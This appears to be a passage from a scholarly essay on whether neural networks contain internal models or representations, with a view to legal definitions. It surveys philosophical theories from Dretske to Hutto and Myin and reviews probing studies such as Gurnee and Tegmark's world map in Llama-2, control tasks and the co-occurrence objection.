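A tree's rings carry information about its age, and a network's activations can carry information about a traffic light in the same sense. Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this by mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, or the uncertainty about it, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning *Y*. Suppose a room is too cold half the time, and the position of the thermostat's strip matches the room's state nine times out of ten, whether or not the room is too cold. Someone who can't see the strip has one bit of uncertainty about the room's state. Seeing the strip reduces that to about 0.47 bits, so the strip carries about 0.53 bits of information about the room.

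Mutual information is symmetric, so the room also carries 0.53 bits about the strip, yet nobody thinks the room represents the strip. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that a system can share a lot of information with its environment without having any state that represents it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representation from information on the ground that only a representation can be false.

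Fred Dretske tried to explain representation in terms of information. As Marco Facchin recounts in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Dretske at first held that a state *V* indicates a fact *T* only if *T* is certain given *V*, so that *P*(*T*|*V*) = 1. This made error impossible. For example, a security camera might have an alarm state that occurs for burglars and sometimes for large dogs. When the state occurs, neither a burglar nor a large dog is certain, but "burglar or large dog" is, so the state would indicate that and the camera would never be wrong.

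Dretske later required only that *V* make *T* more likely, but added that the state must have a function. On the revised theory, a state represents *T* if the system has that state *because* it indicates *T*, whether through learning, evolution or an engineer's design. The camera has its alarm state because the state indicates burglars, so when a dog triggers it, the camera misrepresents the dog as a burglar. Ruth Millikan also relies on function, but she focuses on what uses the state. A honeybee's dance represents nectar in a certain direction because bees that followed such dances in the past did well when there was nectar there, so the dance is wrong if there is none today.

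The usual test of whether a theory distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it is whether it allows for misrepresentation. Facchin notes that the level of the sea indicates the position of the moon but cannot misrepresent it, so the sea does not represent the moon. The thermostat passes this test because its makers included the strip for the way its shape indicates the temperature, and if a lamp heats the strip in a cold room, the strip misrepresents the room's temperature. In the vacuum with the lookup table, the sensor state that selects an entry can likewise misrepresent the vacuum's location.

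These theories make representation depend on history, which is awkward for a court. Two networks with identical weights could represent different things if developers had trained them for different purposes, just as identical scorecards can have different legal status under a test of how lenders built them. An expert would then need training records as well as activations, and the internal-structure reading would partly turn into the building-process reading. Harding observes that an artificial network's function is easier to state than a brain's, because developers train networks against an explicit measure of success. But developers usually train language models in several rounds with different measures, and it is unclear which round determines the function.

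### The job description challenge

William Ramsey thinks that theories like Dretske's count far too many states as representations. In a 2007 book, he argued that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain both what the state is about and what it does inside the system that makes it worth calling a representation. He named the second demand the job description challenge. Dretske's theory may explain what a thermostat's strip is about, but it gives the strip no job beyond being a step in a causal chain.

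Facchin illustrates the problem with a gun. The position of the firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin for that reason. The pin therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet hardly anyone would say that a gun contains a representation of its trigger. If the strip in a thermostat works the same way, it is not a representation either.

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has another temperature as its goal. He and Facchin disagree about how much a state has to do to count as a representation, not about how thermostats work, so no experiment on a thermostat would resolve their disagreement. The difference could matter a great deal in law, because a statute that required no more of a "model" than Chalmers requires of a representation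 would cover ordinary home thermostats.

Ramsey accepts that a state can meet his challenge by working the same way as something everyone already calls a representation. The most popular candidate is a map.

### Shared structure and Newman's objection

A floor plan is useful because its parts stand in the same relations as the rooms. More exactly, a set of internal states shares the structure of a target if there is a way *f* of pairing each state with a part of the target such that

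*R*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *S*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

where *R* is a relation among the states and *S* is a relation among the parts of the target. In the vacuum's grid, *R* links neighbouring squares and *S* links neighbouring patches of floor. Robert Cummins held that what a representation can stand for depends on its structure alone. On his view, error arises when a system applies a representation to a target with a different structure, such as an old floor plan to a flat with a new wall.

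Requiring a model to share structure with what it represents rules out almost nothing. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection with the right number of things has any given structure, because in logic a relation is just a set of pairs.

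Suppose a flat has a hall that opens onto three other rooms. Any four coins can be given the same structure if we pick one coin and define a relation that holds between it and each of the other three, and between no other coins. Four coins form six pairs, and a relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. All 64 exist among the coins, including the pattern of doors in every four-room flat.

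An expert witness could do the same with any four activations in any network. Her testimony that they share the structure of the flat would be true but worthless as evidence. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns "a given, definite, relation", so someone has to specify the relation before looking for a match.

### How use answers the objection

Requiring that the system use the shared structure determines which relation counts. Like Nicholas Shea, on whose work they draw, Paweł Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold in *Structural representations* (2017) that a shared structure matters only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must affect whether the system succeeds. The vacuum plans its route by stepping from each square to a neighbouring one,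 so the neighbour relation affects where it goes, whereas nothing responds to the relation that the philosopher invented for the coins.

Shea uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to show how a match can exist without being used. The monkeys have different calls for different predators. Suppose higher-pitched calls happened to go with taller predators. This match in order would not help the monkeys, because they respond to each call separately.

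Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose an experimental test of the requirement. If a system exploits a similarity, changing the degree of similarity should change how well the system performs. Their example is a rat that has learned its way around a maze. The rat's hippocampus contains place cells, which are neurons that each fire at a particular location. Cells for nearby locations tend to fire together. If an experimenter could distort this pattern, the rat should get worse at finding food as the distortion increased.

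Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the state of the rat's brain determines what the rat does, but its success also depends on the maze. This answers a sceptic who might say that the brain's similarity to the maze explains nothing extra, because the experimenter has changed only the brain. An engineer could test the point with the vacuum in four trials, giving it either the correct floor plan or a mirror image and running it in either the original flat or a mirror-image flat. If the vacuum relies on similarity, it should get home when the plan matches the flat and get lost when it doesn't. The mirrored plan would then lead to failure in one flat and success in the other, so no property of the plan alone could explain the results.

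The thermostat's strip also shares a structure with its target, since it bends further as the room gets warmer. But the thermostat doesn't depend on this similarity to work. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine a strip whose shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would still work, as long as each shape produced the right response. Similarly, an engineer could shuffle the entries in the lookup table without affecting where the vacuum goes. Neither device contains a model on this account, even though the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby have a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

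Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a model inside a system can guide its behaviour. Someone who turns left whenever she reaches the church is reacting to the city, while someone who follows satellite navigation is relying on a stored map, which she could also use at home to plan next year's trip. Rats may do something similar, since their place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to routes while the animals are asleep or planning.

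### A smoke alarm that meets the standard

Facchin argues that devices containing no representations can satisfy even demanding structural theories of representation. He takes four conditions from Gładziejewski's earlier work. To count as a representation, a state must share its target's structure, guide action through that structure, be able to work without contact with the target, and produce errors that the system can detect.

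Facchin then designs a smoke alarm that meets all four. It hangs on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce a heavy toxic smoke that stays near the floor, out of the alarm's reach. A capacitor in the alarm charges while the fire burns and then slowly discharges, which keeps the bell ringing after the fire is out. A longer fire produces more heavy smoke and more charge, so the charge tracks the amount of heavy smoke. If a heat sensor does not confirm the fire, a timer stops the bell. Facchin thinks the capacitor is clearly just a battery.

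Facchin concludes that his devices are not representations, but this isn't that clear. The capacitor's falling charge stands in for the clearing smoke much as Kelvin's pulleys stand in for the tide, and Craik might have called the capacitor a model. Facchin anticipates this objection but defends his answer largely by appealing to intuition, so a reader with different intuitions could accept every fact about the circuit and still reject his conclusion.

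He also argues that every working detector exploits at least a match in timing, because its states have to occur in the same order as its target's states. This argument seems weaker, because if each state is right when it occurs, the states will already be in the right order, and the match in order adds nothing further to the detector's success.

### Philosophers who would not look for a model

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. He calls this the intentional stance. People use it on each other without examining anyone's brain, and it works on machines too. In one of his examples, a programmer remarks that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, although nothing in the code corresponds to that thought.

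If Dennett is right, a regulator could learn what a system believes from behavioural tests alone. But he also considered internal states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes his 1978 view that the content of such a state "must be a function of its function in the system". Opponents object that behaviour doesn't show which internal process produced it. As Yetman points out, a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, including one that another system computes by planning.

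Frances Egan agrees that scientists should look inside a system, but thinks they will find computation there. She treats statements about what a state represents as a gloss that connects the computation to a task people care about. A circuit that computes a running average, for example, might be part of a thermostat or a share-trading program. The mathematics explains the circuit equally well whether people describe the result as an average temperature or an average price. Egan could accept every outcome of the four trials with the vacuum, and would deny only that they reveal a further fact about content.

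On Egan's view, a court could still apply a legal test that refers to internal models. Lawyers often describe things in ways that depend on a purpose, and the court could choose the gloss that best serves the statute. But in choosing, it would be interpreting the law, and interpretability researchers have no special authority on that.

Rodney Brooks based his case against internal models on the mobile robots he built at MIT in the 1980s. They had no central model of their surroundings, only layers of simple connections between sensors and motors. He argued that a robot often does better by sensing the world directly than by consulting a model of it. Facchin describes some later robots, called DidaBots, that gather scattered cubes into clusters without any plan of the arena. A DidaBot has sensors on its sides but cannot sense what is directly in front of it, so it pushes along any cube it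 runs into. When it senses another cube at its side, it turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. Competent behaviour is therefore weak evidence of an internal world model, though some robots do have one, such as a vacuum with a floor plan.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more radical claim. They accept that information is everywhere, but argue that nobody has explained how it could give rise to content, which can be true or false. They think content depends on social practices, such as language, in which people hold one another to standards of correctness. On this view, the floor plan on the owner's phone is a map because she reads it as one, while the same data inside the vacuum merely cause it to move.

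Facchin distinguishes derived content from original content, and this may reduce what is at stake in court. A mug can represent Napoleon if people agree that it does, and its content is then derived from them. Minds are supposed to have original content, which depends on nobody's interpretation. A statute about models probably doesn't require original content. An engineer who designs a robot vacuum to store a floor plan as a grid has already determined what the grid stands for, and that should be enough. Hutto and Myin's argument has more force against a trained network, because nobody assigned a meaning to its activations.

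### The verdicts

The table shows what each theory implies about whether the three devices contain a model or, on the less demanding theories, a representation.

| Theory | What it requires | Thermostat | Lookup table | Vacuum with floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craik | A working replica on which to try out actions | No | No | Yes |
| Dretske and Millikan | A state with the function of indicating something | Yes | Yes, of the vacuum's position | Yes |
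| Ramsey | A state that works as a map or other familiar representation does | No | No | Yes |
| Cummins, without a requirement of use | Shared structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Shared structure that the system exploits | No | No | Yes |
| Dennett | Behaviour that people can predict by attributing beliefs | In a minimal sense | Yes, if it behaves like a planner | Yes |
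| Egan | A description that helps to explain a task | If useful | If useful | If useful |
| Brooks | A central model that guides behaviour | No | No | Yes, but it may be unnecessary |
| Hutto and Myin | A social practice that sets standards of correctness | No | No | Only for people who read it |

Shea's theory belongs in more than one row, because he allows either correlation or shared structure to give a state content if it explains how the system performs its task. The floor plan counts as a model under most of the theories, but they differ on whether the thermostat does. With a neural network, researchers first have to find out which of the devices it resembles.

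### Lookup tables and language models

Some critics suspect that large language models are enormous lookup tables that retrieve patterns from their training text. Yetman argues against this from how the models handle unfamiliar cases. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them might.

Yetman cites an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave a language model 60 examples of colours from one part of the spectrum, each with a numerical code and a name. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34% of the time. When the researchers rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%, compared with 13% when they assigned the names at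 random. The model could hardly have memorised the rotated pairs, so it seems to have relied on the structure of the space. Yetman considers such results strong evidence against a lookup table, but not proof of representation.

A looser lookup table might also handle new cases. A translation program could group English words by the letters they share, match "kitty" to the group for "kitten" and answer *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups would represent features of the input. If so, there is no sharp boundary between retrieving an answer and representing something, and a court could not rely on the label "lookup table" to decide a case.

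### Criteria for neural networks

Harding proposes three criteria that philosophers with different theories can accept. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. She describes them as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition.

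In one of her imaginary cases, a developer has trained the language model BERT to judge grammar, and the model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the network treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could use a probe to test whether the activations carry information about nouns and verbs, and an intervention to test whether the network uses that information. The explanation also assumes that activations can misrepresent a word, since "waltzes" is a noun here.

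*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies the same criteria to networks that compare pictures of faces. One internal variable tracks whether two faces have the same expression, and the network needs the right value to give the right answer. If this variable has the value for "same" when the expressions differ, and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to explain the mistake as a misrepresentation.

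Yetman sets three conditions for representation, and misrepresentation is not one of them. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information the system can exploit, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. For example, when someone moves the charger and updates its recorded position, the vacuum with the floor plan can find a new route, but the one with the lookup table still goes to the old spot.

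His reason is that accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who stays on the highways does well with a map of Toronto that gets all the other streets wrong, and someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round reliably gets lost. These examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but they don't show that a state could represent something without any possibility of being wrong. A court that understands a model as something that can be accurate or inaccurate would therefore still need Harding's third criterion.

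Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation for one task at a time, whereas a map helps its owner travel between any two points. This is a reason for regulators to test a network on several tasks before concluding that it has a model of anything.

The standard of error can come from the researcher's assumptions. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a brain state that responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces. The state counts as misrepresenting such an object only if the researcher assumes that faces are what matters to the animal. If the state's role is to pick out anything face-like, it has made no mistake. A researcher can also introduce a standard by assuming that only information in a certain format is usable, such as information that a weighted sum can extract. The mistakes of the best possible weighted sum then count as misrepresentations.

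### Propositions and surroundings

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to identify propositional attitudes as well as concepts. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", with an attitude, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a network, the network could be representing either an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers who know the proposition still need to know the attitude, because a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. A model in the legal sense presumably describes how things are, so evidence that a network encodes a proposition would be incomplete without evidence of the network's attitude towards it.

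Chalmers links probes to theories based on information, and interventions to theories based on use. Together, the two methods make a stronger case than either does alone. Evidence of use without evidence of information can mislead. In one line of research, editing a language model's weights led it to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and even to recommend flying there to see it. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed something the model used, but apparently not a robust belief about where the tower is.

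His long-term goal is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. Such a record would be valuable evidence in court, but he says no broad and reliable technique for producing one exists yet.

A complete record of the network's activations might not be enough to produce such a log. Many philosophers follow Hilary Putnam in thinking that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. For example, two vacuums in identical flats could store identical grids, yet each grid would be a plan of a different flat. Chalmers suggests that researchers either include facts about the surroundings or restrict themselves to content that depends only on what is inside the system. A company that submits its trained model as evidence may therefore also have to document where and how people use it.

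Another question is which states a model should track. Gupta and Pruthi discuss a computer imagined by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which uses falling dominoes to test whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. Someone who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that none of its neighbours fell, but the better explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi argue against adding "641 is prime" to the model as another state, because if any abstract fact can be a state, the idea of a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute. They dispute the claim that having a world model amounts to human-like understanding, but none of the statutes requires such understanding.

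### What experiments could decide

Researchers can test whether a network carries and uses information about some fact. They can also change the relations among its internal states to see whether the network depends on those relations or only on each state separately. And they can vary both the internal state and the surroundings, as in the four trials with the vacuum, to see whether success depends on the match between them. Such results could settle whether a particular network contains a model in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's sense. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg have proposed a mathematical definition that makes a related question precise.

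No experimental result would settle whether a detector such as a thermostat counts as a representation, because the two sides already agree about how thermostats work. An experiment on a network also couldn't show whether the network's training history is part of what makes its states representations, or whether content is just a gloss we put on its workings. Experiments can reveal a network's errors only after someone has decided what its task is.

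A legislature could settle these points for legal purposes by defining "model" more precisely. Without such a definition, a court might look to the OECD's 2019 chapter, which counted a credit-scoring formula as a model. Dretske's theory can accommodate the formula, because an applicant's score has the function of indicating whether she will repay. It is much harder to find a structure in the formula that matches the structure of anything outside it. If a court follows the OECD's example, the test will be so easy to meet that interpretability evidence will seldom matter. A structural theory would give researchers something definite to look for but would probably exclude a system that the drafters had in mind.

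## Experiments that decode the state of the world from a network

Engineers know where a robot vacuum stores its floor plan because they wrote the code. Nobody decides where a trained network stores anything, so researchers have to search its activations, mostly with probes, for states that match the outside world. In one well-known case, they looked for a map of the Earth.

### Training and scoring a probe

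Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and recorded the activations at every layer as the model processed the end of the name. In the smallest model, the activations at each layer are 4,096 numbers per name. They set some places aside for testing and used the rest to fit a probe that predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those numbers.

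If *H* is the table of activations, with one row per place, and *C* is the table of true coordinates, fitting the probe means finding the weights *B* that minimise

‖*C* − *HB*‖² + *λ*‖*B*‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training places. Researchers set *λ* by leaving out some training places and checking how well the probe predicts them.

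They then score the probe on the test places, usually with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than guessing the average for every place scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. When the fact is a category, such as the colour of a traffic light, researchers report the percentage of correct answers instead.

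A linear probe uses only weighted sums. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can extract facts that no weighted sum can.

### A definition built on probes

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this procedure into a definition. Its example is a network that steers a robot vacuum. The world *W* is the living room with the robot in it. A camera acts as a function *α* from *W* to the inputs *X*, which are images. The network *f* turns each image into motor commands *Y*. Splitting *f* at some layer gives *f*₁, which computes the activations *Z* from the image, and *f*₂, which computes the commands from *Z*.

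Let *M* be the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain *M* as a world model if there is a simple map *φ*₁ from *W* to *M* and a simple map *g* from *Z* to *M* such that

*φ*₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ *α*

where ∘ means applying the function on the right first. In words, locating the robot by looking at the room gives the same answer as photographing the room, running the first part of the network and applying the probe *g*.

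If the maps did not have to be simple, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because someone could choose any *g* and then define *φ*₁ as whatever made the equation true. This is a version of Newman's objection. Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes the researcher specifies in advance. The class for *g* is often linear functions, while the class for *φ*₁ may have to be functions that a person can understand, which is a vague standard. The equation only has to hold approximately, because few networks compute anything perfectly.

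Five further conditions distinguish interesting world models from trivial ones, or say how far a model reaches.

| Condition | In symbols | For the vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No simple *h* from *X* to *M* satisfies *h* = *g* ∘ *f*₁ | No equally simple map gets the position straight from the camera image |
| Emergent | No simple *h* from *Y* to *M* satisfies *h* ∘ *f*₂ = *g* | No simple map gets the position from the motor commands |
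| Causal | For some varying aspect *A* of the output, *h* ∘ *f*₂ = *φ*₂ ∘ *g*, where *h* maps *Y* to *A* and *φ*₂ maps *M* to *A* | The position determines, say, whether the robot turns left |
| Causally complete | *φ*₂ ∘ *g* = *f*₂, where *φ*₂ maps *M* to *Y* | The position determines every motor command |
| Local | The equations hold only for a part *W*′ of *W* | They hold in this flat but perhaps not in others |

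The "learned" condition excludes cases in which the input already contained the model in readable form, and the "emergent" condition excludes those in which the task made the model inevitable. For example, if developers train a network to label reviews as happy or angry, researchers would expect to find the reviewer's mood among its activations. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model in a system like ChatGPT, and suspect that local models are the most researchers can expect in general-purpose systems.

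The definition requires less than Craik did, since the system need not try out actions on its model. In another respect it is stricter than the OECD, which counted a credit-scoring formula as a model. The only internal state in a plain logistic regression is a weighted sum of the applicant's details. Any linear probe of that sum is also a linear function of the input, so if "simple" means linear, the regression cannot contain a learned world model.

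### Control tasks

An accurate probe may have computed much of the answer itself. If the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels.

The main task was to label each word in a collection of annotated text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each distinct word got a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

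In an invented example, a probe tags 95% of words correctly, and an identical probe trained on random tags gets 92% of those right. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 3 percentage points. A probe that can memorise a random tag for nearly every word could also have memorised the real tags, so the 95% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found real cases almost this bad. They probed ELMo, a language network from 2018, with the following results.

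| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and that probes exploit this.

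Later researchers have questioned selectivity as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random labels right, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, based on how briefly the labels can be described given the activations.

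*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes the target property". This goes too far, because random labels test only for memorisation. A probe with high selectivity can still be detecting something that is only correlated with the property.

A probing experiment needs a control for the shortcut the probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

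### A map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark got their best results from the largest model, Llama-2-70B. A linear probe predicted the locations of places with an *R*² of 0.91 worldwide, 0.86 in the United States, and only 0.36 for points of interest in New York City, many of them obscure. Linear probes also predicted the years in which historical figures died (0.84) and the publication dates of newspaper headlines (0.75). Results were generally worse for smaller models. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, which suggests that a weighted sum of the model's activations is enough to recover the information.

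A probe could achieve these scores even if all the network stored about a place's location was its country. The probe could learn from the training coordinates where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. The predictions would look like a map, but the countries' locations would come from the probe's training data rather than from the network.

To test whether the network has coordinates of its own, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time and trained the probe on places in the rest of the world. For each test place, they calculated the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50%. With Llama-2-70B, the figure was 7% when the training data included other places in the same country and 16% when it did not. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction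 but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates, since it might instead store a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

### The co-occurrence objection

A network might also learn geography from which words tend to appear together. Articles about Lyon and Marseille both mention French institutions and food, so a system that tracked only such associations would treat the two cities as similar. Researchers had recovered rough city locations from word statistics long before Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

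Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on their data. He replaced Llama-2's activations with word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words appear near each word in a large body of text. He represented each place by averaging the vectors of the words in its name, without running the name through a network. Linear probes on these averages still reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

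Some of the associations behind this are easy to recognise, although none of the words involved specifies a location. The vectors for places farther east are closer to those for words in British spelling, such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for places farther west are closer to those for the names of American universities.

Much of Llama-2's lead came from putting places in the right country. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position for each place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When he withheld a whole continent from training, probes on every representation he tested did worse than guessing the average.

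Averaged words can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles, which scored 0.79. However, half of Llama-2's predictions were within about 760 kilometres of the true location, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even of places the probe has never seen, does not distinguish a model of the world from word associations. He does not conclude that language models lack world models.

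Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this happens. Let *Pᵢ* be the frequency of word *i*, and *Pᵢⱼ* the frequency with which words *i* and *j* appear near each other. Suppose that for words about places or times

*Pᵢⱼ* = *PᵢPⱼ* *K*(*d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*))

where *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) is the distance between them in space or time and *K* is some function of that distance. In other words, how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict depends only on how far apart the places or times are. Karkada and colleagues prove that, when such words are evenly spaced, their vectors vary in waves along the underlying scale. A linear probe can add up enough of these waves to recover the coordinates, much as a musical synthesiser builds a sound from pure tones.

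The word vectors for the twelve months form a circle, even after researchers delete every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics. Co-occurrences with seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to recover the order.

The co-occurrence objection undermines the inference from a successful probe to a sophisticated internal map, but it is less persuasive as an argument that there is no map. Words for nearby places appear in similar contexts because the places are near each other, and a network that compresses those statistics may end up with states arranged like the places themselves. On Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account, the important question would then be whether the network uses that arrangement. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models do use such geometry in some tasks, including arithmetic that wraps around like the months of the year.

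The objection does bear on whether a world model is "learned". Li and colleagues use word co-occurrence as an example of data that already contain a rough linear model of the world, and say that more work is needed to show that Llama-2's map is learned. The answer depends on what counts as the input. If it is the name that the model receives, the later layers add to the map. In Barenholtz's comparison, averaging Llama-2-7B's own starting vectors for the parts of a name gives 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, and processing by the later layers accounts for the rise to 0.88. If the input is the statistics of the whole training text, it already contained much of the map.

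### Newer decoding experiments

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looks for an internal model of the layout of objects in a small Llama model. The researchers gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly.

The researchers also tested whether spatial relations combine by addition, so that adding the average activations for "above" and "right" gives the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the full set of activations, the sums for the four two-dimensional diagonals were on average 67 degrees away from the true directions, not far from the 90 degrees expected of unrelated directions. After the researchers reduced the activations to a low-dimensional space, the average fell to 6 degrees. When they repeated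 the test with three-dimensional relations such as "above and behind", the match was looser, at about 20 degrees on average. A small part of the activations therefore has spatial structure, but most of what the network computed about these sentences lies outside that part.

The sentences also name the relation outright, which is a harder problem. A probe could succeed by detecting the word "above", and then the model of space would fail the "learned" condition. A better test would use descriptions that require the reader to work out the relation.

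*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided both this problem and most of the co-occurrence objection. The researchers used simple random machines that move between hidden states and print letters, with different probabilities in each state. An observer who sees only the letters can't know the machine's state, but can calculate the probability of each state. The researchers gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters and tried to decode these probabilities from the models' activations.

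The researchers used 40 machines, 30 of which they had designed for the experiment, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Linear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among positions in the sequence, the probes could decode almost nothing.

Balcells and colleagues also considered whether the activations might contain only predictions of the next letter, which a language model has to compute anyway. For two of the four families of machines, the activations carried more information about the hidden state than the correct next-letter probabilities do. In one of the other families, the hidden state and those probabilities are mathematically interchangeable, so no linear probe could tell them apart. A world model that a probe could recover just as easily from the output would not be "emergent". The probe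 scores should also be discounted somewhat, because probes did surprisingly well on sequences with little or no hidden structure.

Probes of vision networks raise the same doubts as probes of text networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed a vision network called DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. The probe scored 0.88 on the trained network and 0.33 on the same network with random weights, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned the penalty *λ* for the random network. Although the random network is untrained, it transforms an image in so many ways that some weighted sum of the results will roughly track a person's position. The researchers show that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying fact.

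They therefore reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the positions could explain. The positions explained 18% of it in the trained network and 2% in the random one. Training had clearly strengthened the relationship between the activations and the positions, but the positions still did not explain most of the variation.

More elaborate decoders make it harder to separate the network's contribution from the researcher's, because a decoder with built-in rules about how the world works needs less information from the network. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) tracks changing facts in stories, using decoders with built-in rules about how those facts change. The decoders recover the sequence of events accurately, but the paper warns readers to take account of these assumptions and of the labels used in training.

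### What success and failure prove

If a probe predicts a fact in new cases much better than suitable controls do, the activations carry information about that fact in a form that kind of probe can decode. This satisfies Harding's first criterion for representation, that a state carries information about something. Good controls can also show that the network, rather than the probe, did most of the computation behind the predictions.

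Decoding a fact from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that fact. A network can encode a traffic light's colour but brake for some other reason. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point about their own probes, and Li and colleagues point out that later layers may not use the activations that encode the fact.

Tehenan and colleagues may have found something similar. After getting near-perfect probe results, they pushed the activations towards each relation and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for "above" but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". The intervention may have been too crude for "behind", but the probe's accuracy did not predict the difference.

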